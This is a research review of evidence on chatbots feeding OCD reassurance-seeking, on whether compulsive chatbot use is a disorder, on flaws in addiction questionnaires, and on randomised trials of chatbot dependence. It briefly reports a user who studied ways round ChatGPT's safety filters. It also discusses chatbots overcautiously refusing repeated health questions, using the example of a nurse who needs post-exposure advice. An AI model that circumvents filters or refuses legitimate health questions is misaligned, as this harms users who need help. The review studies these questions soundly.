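Most of the evidence consists of theory, case reports and people's own accounts. Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that ERP depends on. Golden and Aboujaoude propose a similar theory for both OCD and anxiety disorders, in which repeated chatbot conversations reinforce avoidance. Aboujaoude told Crisis Now that people who take their doubts to a chatbot for reassurance are a very common example of what clinicians are seeing. This testimony is useful, but it doesn't measure how many people do this.

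Barkhuff's study is the largest collection of first-hand accounts, with 100 posts from one OCD forum on Reddit. In 31 posts, people described compulsively seeking reassurance from AI, confessing to it or having it make decisions. Obsessions about AI, such as a fear that it would destroy the world, appeared in 35 posts, and some posts described both. One person had found it helpful to confess to ChatGPT and then panicked about who might read the confessions. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and coded them alone, so the study shows what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are. A few posters were positive, including one who said that AI reassurance always got them out of a spiral. Someone would be expected to report that relief whatever happened later.

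Cause and effect are hard to separate in both cases. A flare-up of Ashton's OCD may have led him to use the AI. Hailey used ChatGPT several times a day during a breakup or while applying to graduate school, but could go for days without it when life was calmer, so distress drove some of her use. Armstrong used no standard measures and does not claim that ChatGPT caused Hailey's difficulties. But asking it to predict the outcome of her applications made Hailey more distressed, and she still found it hard to stop.

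The evidence for health anxiety is no better. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* finds the mechanism plausible but says that direct evidence of AI causing cyberchondria "is not yet established". A Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, even suggests the opposite for some people, because respondents who trusted AI more reported a smaller increase in anxiety (a correlation of −0.538). Perhaps the answers reassured them, or perhaps anxious people trusted the answers less afterwards. The survey asked about trust and anxiety at the same time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

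The case against chatbots therefore rests on an analogy with reassurance from relatives. The analogy is fairly good, because clinicians have long seen how such reassurance affects people with OCD, and a chatbot can provide it faster and more often. This supports the claim that a chatbot can sustain compulsions in someone who already has the disorder. Nobody knows how large that effect is, and none of this evidence shows that a chatbot can cause OCD.

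### Tests of the models

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (2025) tested chatbots with two scripted prompts for each of five symptoms, including obsessive and compulsive behaviour. The models struggled with the OCD prompts, and across all the symptoms they did significantly worse than 16 human therapists. But two prompts are very few, and the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now well out of date.

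*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test, with more encouraging results. A language model played users with five psychological vulnerabilities and six aims, such as seeking reassurance or wanting a bond with the chatbot. In 810 conversations with nine chatbots, it tried to draw out harmful replies, which another model scored from 1 to 10. Concerning behaviour was lowest for simulated users with OCD and for users who mainly wanted reassurance. The exceptions were users with OCD who sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky action. Newer models generally did better than older ones, apart from Grok.

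That is good evidence that chatbots rarely say anything alarming to someone with OCD, but weaker evidence that they don't feed compulsions. No conversation lasted more than ten turns, the models had no memory of earlier ones, and no simulated user returned on another day, so the test could not have reproduced behaviour like Ashton's two months of uploads. Even for OCD, scores rose gradually over the turns, and any risk in those conversations tended to involve dependence, avoidance and reassurance. However, when the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, later replies were also safer for at least five turns, so a chatbot that corrects itself early may keep giving safer replies.

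### Chatbots that help

Chatbots can also discourage compulsions, though not reliably. One of Barkhuff's posters reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another said that it had encouraged their compulsions. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients could instruct a chatbot to decline reassurance and refer them back to their therapist. Models don't always follow such instructions, and a distressed patient can open a new session without them. Some patients might also start checking that the chatbot still declines, which would be a new compulsion.

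They would rather treat the questions as ERP treats any other ritual. The man might first allow himself one question, with no follow-up or rewording, then make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and later make them without it. His therapist would need to watch for him taking his questions to Google or back to his wife instead. They would leave his practical uses, such as drafting emails, alone. No trial has tested this approach.

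A chatbot could also help with the exposure itself, for instance by suggesting exercises or rehearsing what to do when the urge comes. Zaboski and colleagues suggest judging whether this is still help by whether the patient stopped because the task was finished or because the answer finally felt right. Someone who repeatedly revises a list of exposures until it feels perfect is performing a ritual, even though the list is meant for therapy. There is little evidence on how well such help works. A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found no significant improvement in anxiety across eight studies, and only one study in the review had used exposure.

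The strongest argument on this side concerns people who have never had treatment. Diagnosis often comes more than ten years after the first symptoms, and chatbots are good at telling people to get help. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models descriptions of 19 mental health situations, including OCD. When a patient or caregiver seemed to be asking, 95% of replies recommended a professional, although the automated judge that counted them was somewhat more likely than human coders to count a reply as a recommendation. On a scale from −3 to +3, the models rated sertraline and fluvoxamine, two antidepressants that doctors prescribe for OCD, +3.0 and +2.9. One such conversation could help a great deal for someone who has spent years thinking they are just a worrier. In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial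 Intelligence*, Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 adults with OCD in 2024 and found that many were open to using AI alongside a clinician but not instead of one.

### Recognising a reassurance question

Language models can recognise OCD when someone describes the whole case. *Large language models outperform mental and medical health care professionals* found that models identified the disorder from written descriptions more accurately than clinicians did. The test used 51 descriptions of OCD and 21 of other disorders, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, and the models were from 2024. But the man with the door handle gives the model only a question about HIV that anyone might ask.

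By the tenth question, the feared outcome has stayed the same, each answer has produced another doubt, and he is asking for a certainty that no one could give. A model could plausibly detect this pattern within one conversation, because all of it is in the text. Detecting it across several conversations is much harder, because each new chat starts without the earlier ones unless the product stores them, and he can always switch to a different chatbot. Ashton's questions would be difficult to detect even with memory, because he was often asking about a new mark.

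A chatbot can also do harm by withholding answers from someone who needs them. Suppose a nurse pricks herself with a used needle and asks ten anxious questions about HIV in ten minutes. She has had a real exposure, and preventive drugs work only if she starts them within about three days. If the chatbot treats her as a reassurance seeker and declines to answer, she could delay treatment. Many people could be in her position, since OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, a figure that *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) repeats. The same editorial criticises chatbots for reassuring people too easily, for example by suggesting that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. Adding a warning to every reply would not solve the problem, because an anxious person will then ask about the warning. A position paper,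 *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), argues that overcautious health replies are also dangerous.

Barkhuff proposes that chatbots stop answering repeated questions, pause conversations that have lasted for hours, or respond differently to topics that are common in OCD. The third measure would affect the nurse from her first message. Responding to repetition is safer, as long as the chatbot answers fully the first time. If the person repeats the question without new facts, the chatbot could briefly say that nothing has changed and ask what they would do if they had to stay unsure. Someone with an ordinary question would lose little, because they could explain what was different.

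The man could get around this rule without meaning to, because the paper cut, the rubbed eye and the reddish mark are all new facts and he believes each one matters. Answering him brings a few more minutes of relief and continues the cycle. But a model that refuses might be refusing the nurse, so when it has no other information, answering is the less dangerous mistake.

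## Is compulsive chatbot use a disorder, and how common is it?

Outside the research on OCD, most of the evidence about people who cannot stop using chatbots comes from what they write about themselves online. Their accounts make it hard to deny that some users lose control of the habit and suffer for it. It is much less clear that these users have a distinct disorder. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists one, and some psychologists think researchers are treating a new habit as an illness. Estimates of how common the problem is range from well under 1% of users to a third.

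### What users report

Shen and colleagues, whose Reddit study is the source of the "AI Genie" idea, looked for forums where people discussed AI using words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". They collected 794 posts and comments from 14 forums, with the posts dating from ChatGPT's release to April 2025. Three coders kept the 334 entries in which people described their own addictive use and dropped those that only discussed the subject. The coders' agreement on a test sample was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so other readers would probably sort most of the entries the same way.

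They found three types of case. In escapist role-play (125 cases), people become so absorbed in a fictional world that they neglect their own lives. One person spent whole days writing prompts and reading about their characters while their schoolwork suffered. Pseudosocial companionship (86 cases) means treating the chatbot as a friend, relative or partner. In an epistemic rabbit hole (13 cases), someone asks one open-ended question after another until their work or well-being suffers. The remaining 110 entries have no type. Some role-players were also lonely or attached to a character, and the coders classified those cases by their dominant theme.

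The rabbit hole is by far the rarest type, though it is the one we would most expect from a general-purpose chatbot. But the types do not correspond neatly to products. For example, one person used ChatGPT for sexual stories and spent a lot of time studying how to get past its safety filters.

The types may also differ in what helps. Of 28 people who simply tried to cut down or quit, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. Among role-players, 18 of 19 entries about taking up a substitute, such as writing stories or a new hobby, reported that it helped. Spending more time with real people helped all four people with chatbot companions who tried it, but none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are tiny, but if larger studies confirmed them, "delete the app" would be poor advice for many people, and a single diagnosis might hide differences that matter for treatment.

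People described symptoms in 197 of the 334 entries. Salience, or preoccupation with the chatbot, was the most common, appearing in 109 entries. Conflict with other parts of life appeared in 63 (about 19% of all entries), relapse in 45 (about 13%) and withdrawal in 38. Conflict and relapse are better evidence of a problem than salience, which may reflect only engagement. Tolerance rarely appeared in its usual form of spending more hours on chatbots. People more often opened additional conversations or began using the chatbot for more things.

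*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower group, teenagers on the companion app Character.AI. The Drexel University researchers searched the app's main Reddit forum for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "rely". They used a language model to pick out posts by people aged 13 to 17 and checked the results by hand, which left 318 posts by 291 accounts. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated that they could not stop, in 40 they put the app before everything else, and in 15 they described a relapse. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, and another had skipped classes to use the app.

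Some of these teenagers stopped or cut down without treatment. In 18 posts, they used the app less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other priorities. In 17, they lost interest because new filters had made the characters dull. A habit that fades when someone starts a relationship looks more like a substitute for company than a lasting disorder, although people also give up drugs when their lives improve.

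The Drexel study found all six of Griffiths' components of addiction, but this is weaker evidence of addiction than it may seem, because the researchers started from the components and looked for posts that fitted them. Some of the matches are loose. They counted being upset by a change to the site as withdrawal, and attachment to a character as salience. A teenager may well grieve when a favourite character disappears, but people also grieve for things they were never addicted to.

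*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study from the same university, covered 3,930 posts relevant to teenagers. Users felt guilt, obligation, grief or distress even when they knew the AI was artificial. Reminding them that the chatbot is only a program is therefore unlikely to be much protection by itself.

Posts like these are good evidence that an experience exists and of how people understand it, but they cannot show how common it is because the researchers looked for people who said they had the problem. The Character.AI forum has over 2.5 million members, but dividing 318 by 2.5 million would not give a meaningful rate, since most people with a bad habit never write about it and those who do may not mention their age. The percentages within each sample are also unreliable as symptom rates, because someone who writes only about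 their grades may be sleeping badly too.

Nobody checked the forum posters' grades, hours of use or medical histories. One teenager began using an app daily as they became depressed, and a reader cannot tell how much of what followed was due to the app. The forums may also influence how people describe themselves. One person in Shen's sample had a dream in which they "relapsed" and ended a "streak" without AI, terms used in recovery groups. These terms may be accurate, but someone who had never read such a forum might have called the same experience a bad habit.

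A clinician can check some of this, although published cases are rare. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who had five virtual lovers, and the chatbot was plainly involved in his distress. But he kept to the new role-play so readily that it is hard to say he had lost control the way a person with a gambling disorder has.

### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

The best-known critique is by three psychologists, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. Their argument has five premises:

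1. New technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopt them suddenly and they change daily life.
2. Researchers have turned everyday behaviour into illness before.
3. At least four scales now measure ChatGPT addiction, and their designers modelled all of them on the criteria for substance use disorders.
4. A behaviour should count as an addiction only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment.
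5. Research on chatbots has not provided that evidence.

They conclude that intensive or habitual chatbot use should not be called an addiction. They warn that the label could lead to needless treatment and to excessive regulation of tools with many benefits.

The history in the first two premises is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish whether compulsive chatbot use is a disorder. WHO recognised gaming disorder even though video games had also caused a panic. The complaint about the scales is stronger, and a closer look at the questionnaires confirms it. The fourth premise sets a reasonable standard of evidence, only slightly stricter than WHO's rule for gaming disorder, which accepts marked distress in place of impairment.

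Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fifth premise, the one that new research can overturn. The critique appeared in early 2025, before either Reddit study. Shen and colleagues, who present their findings partly as a reply, argue that their entries contain concrete examples of the harm the critics could not find, and that leaving a real problem undiagnosed also hurts people. They add that researchers still argue over how to classify gaming disorder but agree that some players are seriously harmed.

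These accounts are good evidence that some people suffer, but they do less to answer critics who asked for robust evidence, because an anonymous account of falling grades does not measure impairment. Shen and colleagues also conclude that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon, which their data cannot establish. In 22 entries, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One of them had long struggled with it before Character.AI made it far more intense. Another person had been addicted to pornography for years. To show that chatbot addiction is distinct, researchers would need to show that it is not just an older problem in a new form.

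Most people who drink never become dependent on alcohol, but doctors still treat alcoholism. A chatbot could likewise be useful to almost everyone and seriously harm a few. This comparison helps answer the objection that chatbots cannot be addictive because nearly everyone uses them without trouble. The critics are right that chatbots have many benefits when people use them mindfully, but the concern here is about people who can't use them that way.

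The comparison with alcohol shows only that a condition can be rare and still be a disorder. Doctors have independent evidence of what alcohol does to the body, and a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can become dangerously ill. It is still disputed whether chatbots do anything to susceptible people that another absorbing pastime would not.

Vasiliu takes a position between the two camps. Vasiliu's framework lists four signs (loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance, and persistence despite known harm) to help clinicians recognise harmful use without declaring a new illness. Vasiliu describes such use as part of a spectrum that arises from a person's wider psychological and social difficulties, and calls the framework tentative and in need of evidence. A clinician could use it to help the teenager who skips classes without first deciding whether she is addicted.

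The framework avoids much of what the critics object to by dropping salience, tolerance and withdrawal and including impairment. Emotional reliance fits less well than the other three signs, because people can go to a chatbot for comfort without coming to harm, and someone in a rabbit hole may be in trouble without caring about the chatbot at all. It would make more sense to use the other three signs to decide whether there is a problem, and emotional reliance to describe what kind.

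### How the questionnaires can find addiction by assuming it

Suppose a researcher replaces "gambling" with "ChatGPT" in a gambling questionnaire. Students who use ChatGPT for most of their coursework agree that they often think about it, use it more than they did last year, and would be annoyed to lose it. A fifth of the students score above the cut-off, so the researcher reports that a fifth are addicted. But a similar questionnaire about running or reading would also put some enthusiasts above the cut-off. The researcher has assumed, rather than shown, that these answers indicate addiction.

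Vasiliu calls this risk "conceptual tautology". Researchers can avoid it by checking the scores against other evidence. For example, clinicians who did not know the scores could interview high and low scorers who use chatbots for the same number of hours. If the high scorers were much more impaired, the questionnaire would be measuring more than enthusiasm.

Researchers usually borrow questionnaire items from studies of other behaviors to measure compulsive chatbot use. In their review of 37 studies, Dagnino and colleagues found scales adapted from research on social media, mobile apps, smartphones and computers, and one study that used seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Starting from an existing questionnaire is fine, and shared items make it easier to compare technologies, but it is a mistake to treat the borrowed items as proof that the two problems are alike.

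The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) has 11 items based on the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder. Yu and colleagues developed it with 1,040 Taiwanese adults and, according to Vasiliu, found that it performed well. It performed less well in a later Turkish study, *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026), which gave a translation to 301 adults and tested whether all 11 items measured a single trait.

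The test works by prediction. If one trait, such as problematic use, lies behind every answer, then a statistical model can predict how strongly each pair of items should correlate. Researchers compare the predictions with the real answers and summarise the gap in several figures, two of which are standard:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which the items have nothing to do with one another. It is 1 minus the model's misfit divided by the baseline's misfit, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95.
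- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how much misfit is left, after allowing for the size of the sample and the complexity of the model. Here 0 is perfect, and anything up to about 0.08 is adequate.

The model in the Turkish study had a CFI of 0.819, meaning it removed about 82% of the baseline's misfit. Its RMSEA was 0.178. Because the RMSEA is a square root, the misfit behind it is about five times what the 0.08 limit allows. Two other measures of fit also missed the usual limits. Tiring and İslamoğlu still declared the scale valid and reliable.

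The questionnaire's items were highly consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum), which is some evidence that it is reliable. But items can be consistent without measuring a single thing, much as height and weight rise together across a school. The other evidence for its validity was a correlation with a scale of dependence on AI, which is also a questionnaire about heavy reliance on AI. A single total may therefore be misleading, because two people could both score 40 for quite different reasons, though people with high scores may still have been unwell.

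Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, talked to users before writing their questionnaire, which is better practice than changing a word in an old one. They asked 64 Chinese students to rate how dependent they felt on AI from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. They found salience, tolerance, withdrawal and relapse, but they had based the interviews on Griffiths' components and on earlier research into internet, gaming and smartphone addiction, and had chosen these students because they felt dependent.

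The interviews did add a new idea, which Chen and colleagues call cognitive outsourcing, meaning that students let the AI do their thinking. They combined the interviews with items from existing scales and reduced 51 draft items to 20, in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. This four-part structure fitted a new sample of 687 students acceptably (CFI = 0.92, RMSEA = 0.07). The fit supports grouping the items this way, but it doesn't show that people who agree with them have a disorder.

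In another sample of 892 students, higher scores were associated with worse sleep, more depression and more difficulty with friends, family and studies. The field needs outside checks like this, but part of the result follows from the questionnaire. Its negative-impact items already cover trouble with relationships and other activities, so a student who reports that trouble there is likely to report it again on the other measures. Chen and colleagues also describe dependence among students as "relatively high" without giving a score at which dependence begins.

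Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the language of addiction in their questionnaire, *LLM-D12*. They wrote 26 items about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, tested them on 526 people in Britain and kept 12. Six items measure instrumental dependency, such as feeling less confident about decisions without the LLM, and six measure relationship dependency, such as treating it as "a genuine companion". A statistical model that separates the two kinds of dependency had a CFI of 0.958 and an RMSEA of 0.076, and it fitted much better than a model with only one kind.

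This supports the distinction between dependence for tasks and emotional reliance. The doctoral student could score high on one half and low on the other, and a clinician would learn more from the two scores than from a total. People also answered the halves differently. On a scale from 1 to 6, they averaged 3.9 on the item about using the model as a "go-to" for decisions and 2.1 on the item about feeling less need to talk to others. But four of the six instrumental items are about making decisions, so someone who depends on a chatbot for code all day might not score very high.

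Yankouskaya and colleagues point out that several items resembling the usual symptoms of internet addiction dropped out during testing, which they take as a sign that dependency on language models is a new pattern with its own psychology. A simpler explanation for some of the losses is that people often misread reverse-worded items, where agreeing means less dependency. All seven items that failed the first quality check were worded this way. One of them began as a plain statement about spending more time than planned, but after a pilot test the researchers changed it to a statement about spending exactly the time one needs.

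The LLM-D12 questionnaire can show how someone depends on a chatbot, but it cannot identify compulsive use because it has no item about trying and failing to cut down. Its designers accept that a high score need not mean anything is wrong.

| Questionnaire | Where the items come from | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCUS | Proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder | Problematic use, as a single score | The single score fitted badly in the Turkish study by Tiring and İslamoğlu |
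| Conversational AI dependence scale | Older addiction scales, and interviews with students who felt dependent | Uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact | No score at which dependence begins |
| LLM-D12 | The designers' own theory of dependency on language models | Instrumental and relationship dependency, separately | No item on failed attempts to cut down |

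Research on social media shows how a single score can mislead when it combines different kinds of symptoms. Maurage, Billieux and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, re-analysed 190,335 school pupils' answers to a widely used scale, separating salience and tolerance from the other symptoms. Salience and tolerance had almost no link with psychological and sleep problems, while the other symptoms had weak links. A pupil can therefore score closer to "disordered" by agreeing with items that have little to do with being unwell.

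This evidence does not come from a neutral party, since Billieux also co-wrote the "AIholic" critique. Separating the symptoms improved the statistical fit only slightly (the comparative fit index rose from 0.978 to 0.981), so their different links with health are the better argument for separating them. Nobody has run a test this large for chatbots.

### What the scoping review found

Besides collecting definitions, Dagnino and colleagues compared the aim of each study with the questions its participants answered, and the two often failed to match. Of eight studies concerned with emotional dependence, only three measured it with questions about the relationship with the AI. The other five used addiction scales. Several studies of overreliance, the habit of handing one's thinking to AI, measured addiction or compulsive use instead.

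One five-part scale is labeled a measure of dependence on AI, but its parts include a need to appear up to date and a fear of becoming obsolete. Someone who worries that AI will take their job could score high while hardly using AI. Researchers used the scale in five other studies in the review, under various definitions of the problem. If two of these studies have similar results, the reason may only be that both measured anxiety.

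Another common fault is counting ordinary reliance as dependence. Some scales include items such as always preferring to use AI to find information, which a sensible person with a good tool might well agree with. Dagnino and colleagues compare this to relying on a calculator and argue that researchers should explicitly keep a category for beneficial reliance.

Borrowed criteria may count many people who are fine, and they can also miss real problems. Gambling machines do not respond as if they understand the person using them, so gambling research offers no question about preferring the machine's company to a friend's. A lonely man who has gradually stopped seeing people might report no signs of tolerance or withdrawal, and a questionnaire based on those signs would classify him as healthy.

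The people in these studies are also an unusual group. Seventeen of the 37 studies came from China, and 20 used college or university students. Students have deadlines, new tools and strong reasons to use them, so they don't represent chatbot users in general well. Almost all the studies relied on surveys, and most of those surveyed people only once.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Vasiliu describes a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 32.7% showed addictive patterns of AI use. Surveys of Chinese adolescents, which used items adapted from smartphone addiction, found AI dependence in 17.14% and, a semester later, 24.19%. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is less than 1/200 of the Zimbabwean figure.

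Chance explains very little of this result. In a random sample of 248 people, it could easily shift the figure by about six percentage points in either direction, but even the low end would be more than a quarter of the students.

The cut-off can matter far more. Suppose a questionnaire has six yes-or-no symptoms, and each student independently has a 40% chance of agreeing with each one. If three symptoms are enough to count as addicted, 46% of the students qualify. With the same answers, 18% qualify if the cut-off is four, and 0.4% if all six are necessary, as Griffiths intended. In reality, someone who agrees with one symptom is more likely to agree with others, so the gap would be narrower, but it could still be very large.

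The surveys and OpenAI also counted different things. The Zimbabwean survey covered students' academic work, and Vasiliu reports compulsive checking, failed attempts to cut down, and continued reliance on AI despite damage to their studies. A student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT could count as addicted in that survey but would not be counted in OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment. The survey's figure for compulsive checking, an average of 18.3 interactions with AI a day, is also a doubtful sign of addiction, because someone revising an essay could easily reach that number in an hour.

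Local conditions may also have raised the Zimbabwean figure. Poor internet access led students to binge when they could get online, and a shortage of other academic resources made AI more attractive. A student who works with a chatbot for six hours because the connection may be gone tomorrow may be planning sensibly, but looks compulsive on a questionnaire.

Surveys and company estimates also draw on different information. A survey can ask people whether they have tried to stop. A company that looks for signs of compulsive use in conversations can see only what people type, and a programmer who is up at four in the morning for the tenth night in a row may type only requests for code. The company also counts over a single week, while a questionnaire asks about a general pattern, so the company misses people who are struggling but don't use the chatbot that week. It then divides by all its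 users that week, including people who asked for one recipe.

A low estimate of how common compulsive use is suits a company that sells chatbots, and a high one makes a new addiction scale look important. Either estimate could still be accurate, but these interests are a reason to see the full method before relying on it.

Neither the one-third figure nor the 0.15% figure is an estimate of compulsive use. A third is almost certainly too high for chatbot users in general, because of how the surveys chose participants and how easily they count ordinary reliance as a symptom. The 0.15% figure could be too low, because it leaves out people who compulsively use chatbots for tasks, or too high, because it may include people whose attachment does them no harm. To estimate how common compulsive use is, researchers would have to draw a random sample of users, ask about failed attempts to stop, and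 have clinicians interview enough of them to find out who was impaired and whether another condition better explained the impairment.

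## What do experiments show about chatbots causing dependence?

Surveys don't show whether dependence causes distress or results from it. Experiments can get closer to an answer because, if researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, the groups should otherwise be alike, and a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot. Several trials that followed ordinary users for about a month suggest that a chatbot's manner and the topics users discuss with it can affect how attached they become, usually by a small amount. None shows a chatbot causing compulsive use, partly because the researchers recruited general users rather than people prone to it.

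### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three modalities and one of three types of conversation, which made nine groups:

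- **Modality:** text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.
- **Conversation:** open-ended, on any topic; personal, with a daily prompt such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for; or non-personal, with a prompt such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use. They assessed problematic use with the PCUS, the questionnaire whose single score fitted the data poorly in the Turkish study.

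| Group | Average minutes a day | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 0.07 lower | 0.03 lower |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 0.11 lower | 0.04 lower |
| Open-ended conversation | 6.02 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Personal conversation | 5.12 | 0.06 lower | 0.03 lower |
| Non-personal conversation | 4.92 | Higher among people who talked for longer | Higher among people who already scored high |

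The differences in the table are small, at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Dependence was lower with voice than with text, though one might expect a warm voice to create more.

These results are hard to interpret, though, because Fang and colleagues adjusted the comparisons for the time each person spent with the chatbot, and that time depended on the group. People with the engaging voice spent about 40% longer with the chatbot than people who typed. If an engaging voice makes people stay longer, and staying longer makes them more dependent, then adjusting for time removes that harm from the comparison. The voice could look safer per minute while being worse overall. The difference in time is easier to interpret because it compares the randomly assigned groups directly, although listening to a reply may take longer than reading it.

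Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot. Among people who talked for longer, non-personal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence. People who already had high scores for problematic use also ended the month with higher scores if their prompts were non-personal. Fang and colleagues suggest that such users may come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving and lose confidence in their own abilities, but they did not test this explanation.

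The result is evidence that conversations can carry risk even when they are not emotional, which matters for a general-purpose product. It does not establish that talking about history is more habit-forming than talking about one's feelings. The finding about longer conversations is only partly a randomised result, because people chose how long to talk. The personal prompts were also assigned, and answering a researcher's question about gratitude is quite different from going to a chatbot after a quarrel.

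Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whom the same 981 people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Personal conversations were therefore associated with both a lower dependence score and a stronger preference for AI. Someone may come to prefer a chatbot for private matters without being upset when it is unavailable, so a low dependence score in this trial is less reassuring than it seems.

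Shi and colleagues also ran two much shorter experiments, in which 944 people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or another participant. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. About two thirds of the participants had preferred the AI before the conversation started, so most of the gap came from people who talked to a human stranger and then became more willing to talk to a person again.

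### What the trial had no way to measure

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can show how different ways of using ChatGPT compare, but not whether using it made anyone more dependent, lonelier or less lonely than they would otherwise have been. On average, people were less lonely after four weeks and spent less time with others, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

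The dependence scores also started close to the bottom, averaging 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use on scales where 1 is the lowest possible score. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports that the researchers first took these two measures at the end of the first week. The starting scores therefore already include any change in dependence during that week.

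According to the same paper, 2,539 people were recruited, so fewer than two in five finished. The others may have dropped out because they were bored, busy, or uneasy about how much they were using the chatbot, but the results don't show which. The nine groups were at least similar in size at the end, with 99 people in the smallest and 109 on average, which makes it less likely that one condition led many more people to drop out than another.

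### The link with heavy use

The finding that attracted most concern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. This held even after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores.

The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this is a correlation. Fang and colleagues write in a heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness, a causal claim that the design does not support. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because she was lonely, and her score at the start of the trial would not reflect that. The opposite explanation, that long conversations took up her evenings and kept her from her friends, fits the data equally well, and both could be true of the same person.

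The trial's "heavy" users were also heavy only relative to other participants. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. One of the teenagers on the Character.AI forum reported screen time of nearly 13 hours a day. Even the highest use in the trial hardly reached the amounts that people complain about when they say they cannot stop.

Phang and colleagues divide the same participants into tenths by total time spent using the chatbot. The tenths with the most use had statistically significant increases in dependence and problematic use. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. This fits the worry that adjusting for time hides part of an engaging voice's effect.

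Their paper also describes how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional signs such as affection, pet names and requests for support, without any human reading the text. They followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of the signs were very rare in the typical heavy user's conversations, often appearing in less than 1% of them. They appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs mostly declined or stayed level, but they increased in a small group.

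In a survey of 4,076 users, heavy users were likewise slightly more distressed by changes to the model's voice or personality than a random sample of voice users. They were also slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The exact figures are unreliable because people chose whether to answer.

This is observational evidence from the company that sells the product. Phang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the growing emotional use in some people came from the model or from events in their lives. Affectionate conversations also aren't necessarily harmful. The evidence is still useful because it suggests that emotional use is rare in most people and intense in a few. Dependence, if it occurs, may follow the same pattern, and the average score in a trial of ordinary users would then be a poor way to detect it.

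### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

A trial by Kirk and colleagues gave the closest evidence that wanting and liking can separate in chatbot users. They used a steering vector to control the behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings are open to researchers. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, learned from pairs of contrasting replies, and researchers add it to the model's lists to strengthen one trait. They can strengthen the trait further, weaken it or reverse it by multiplying the vector by a larger, smaller or negative number.

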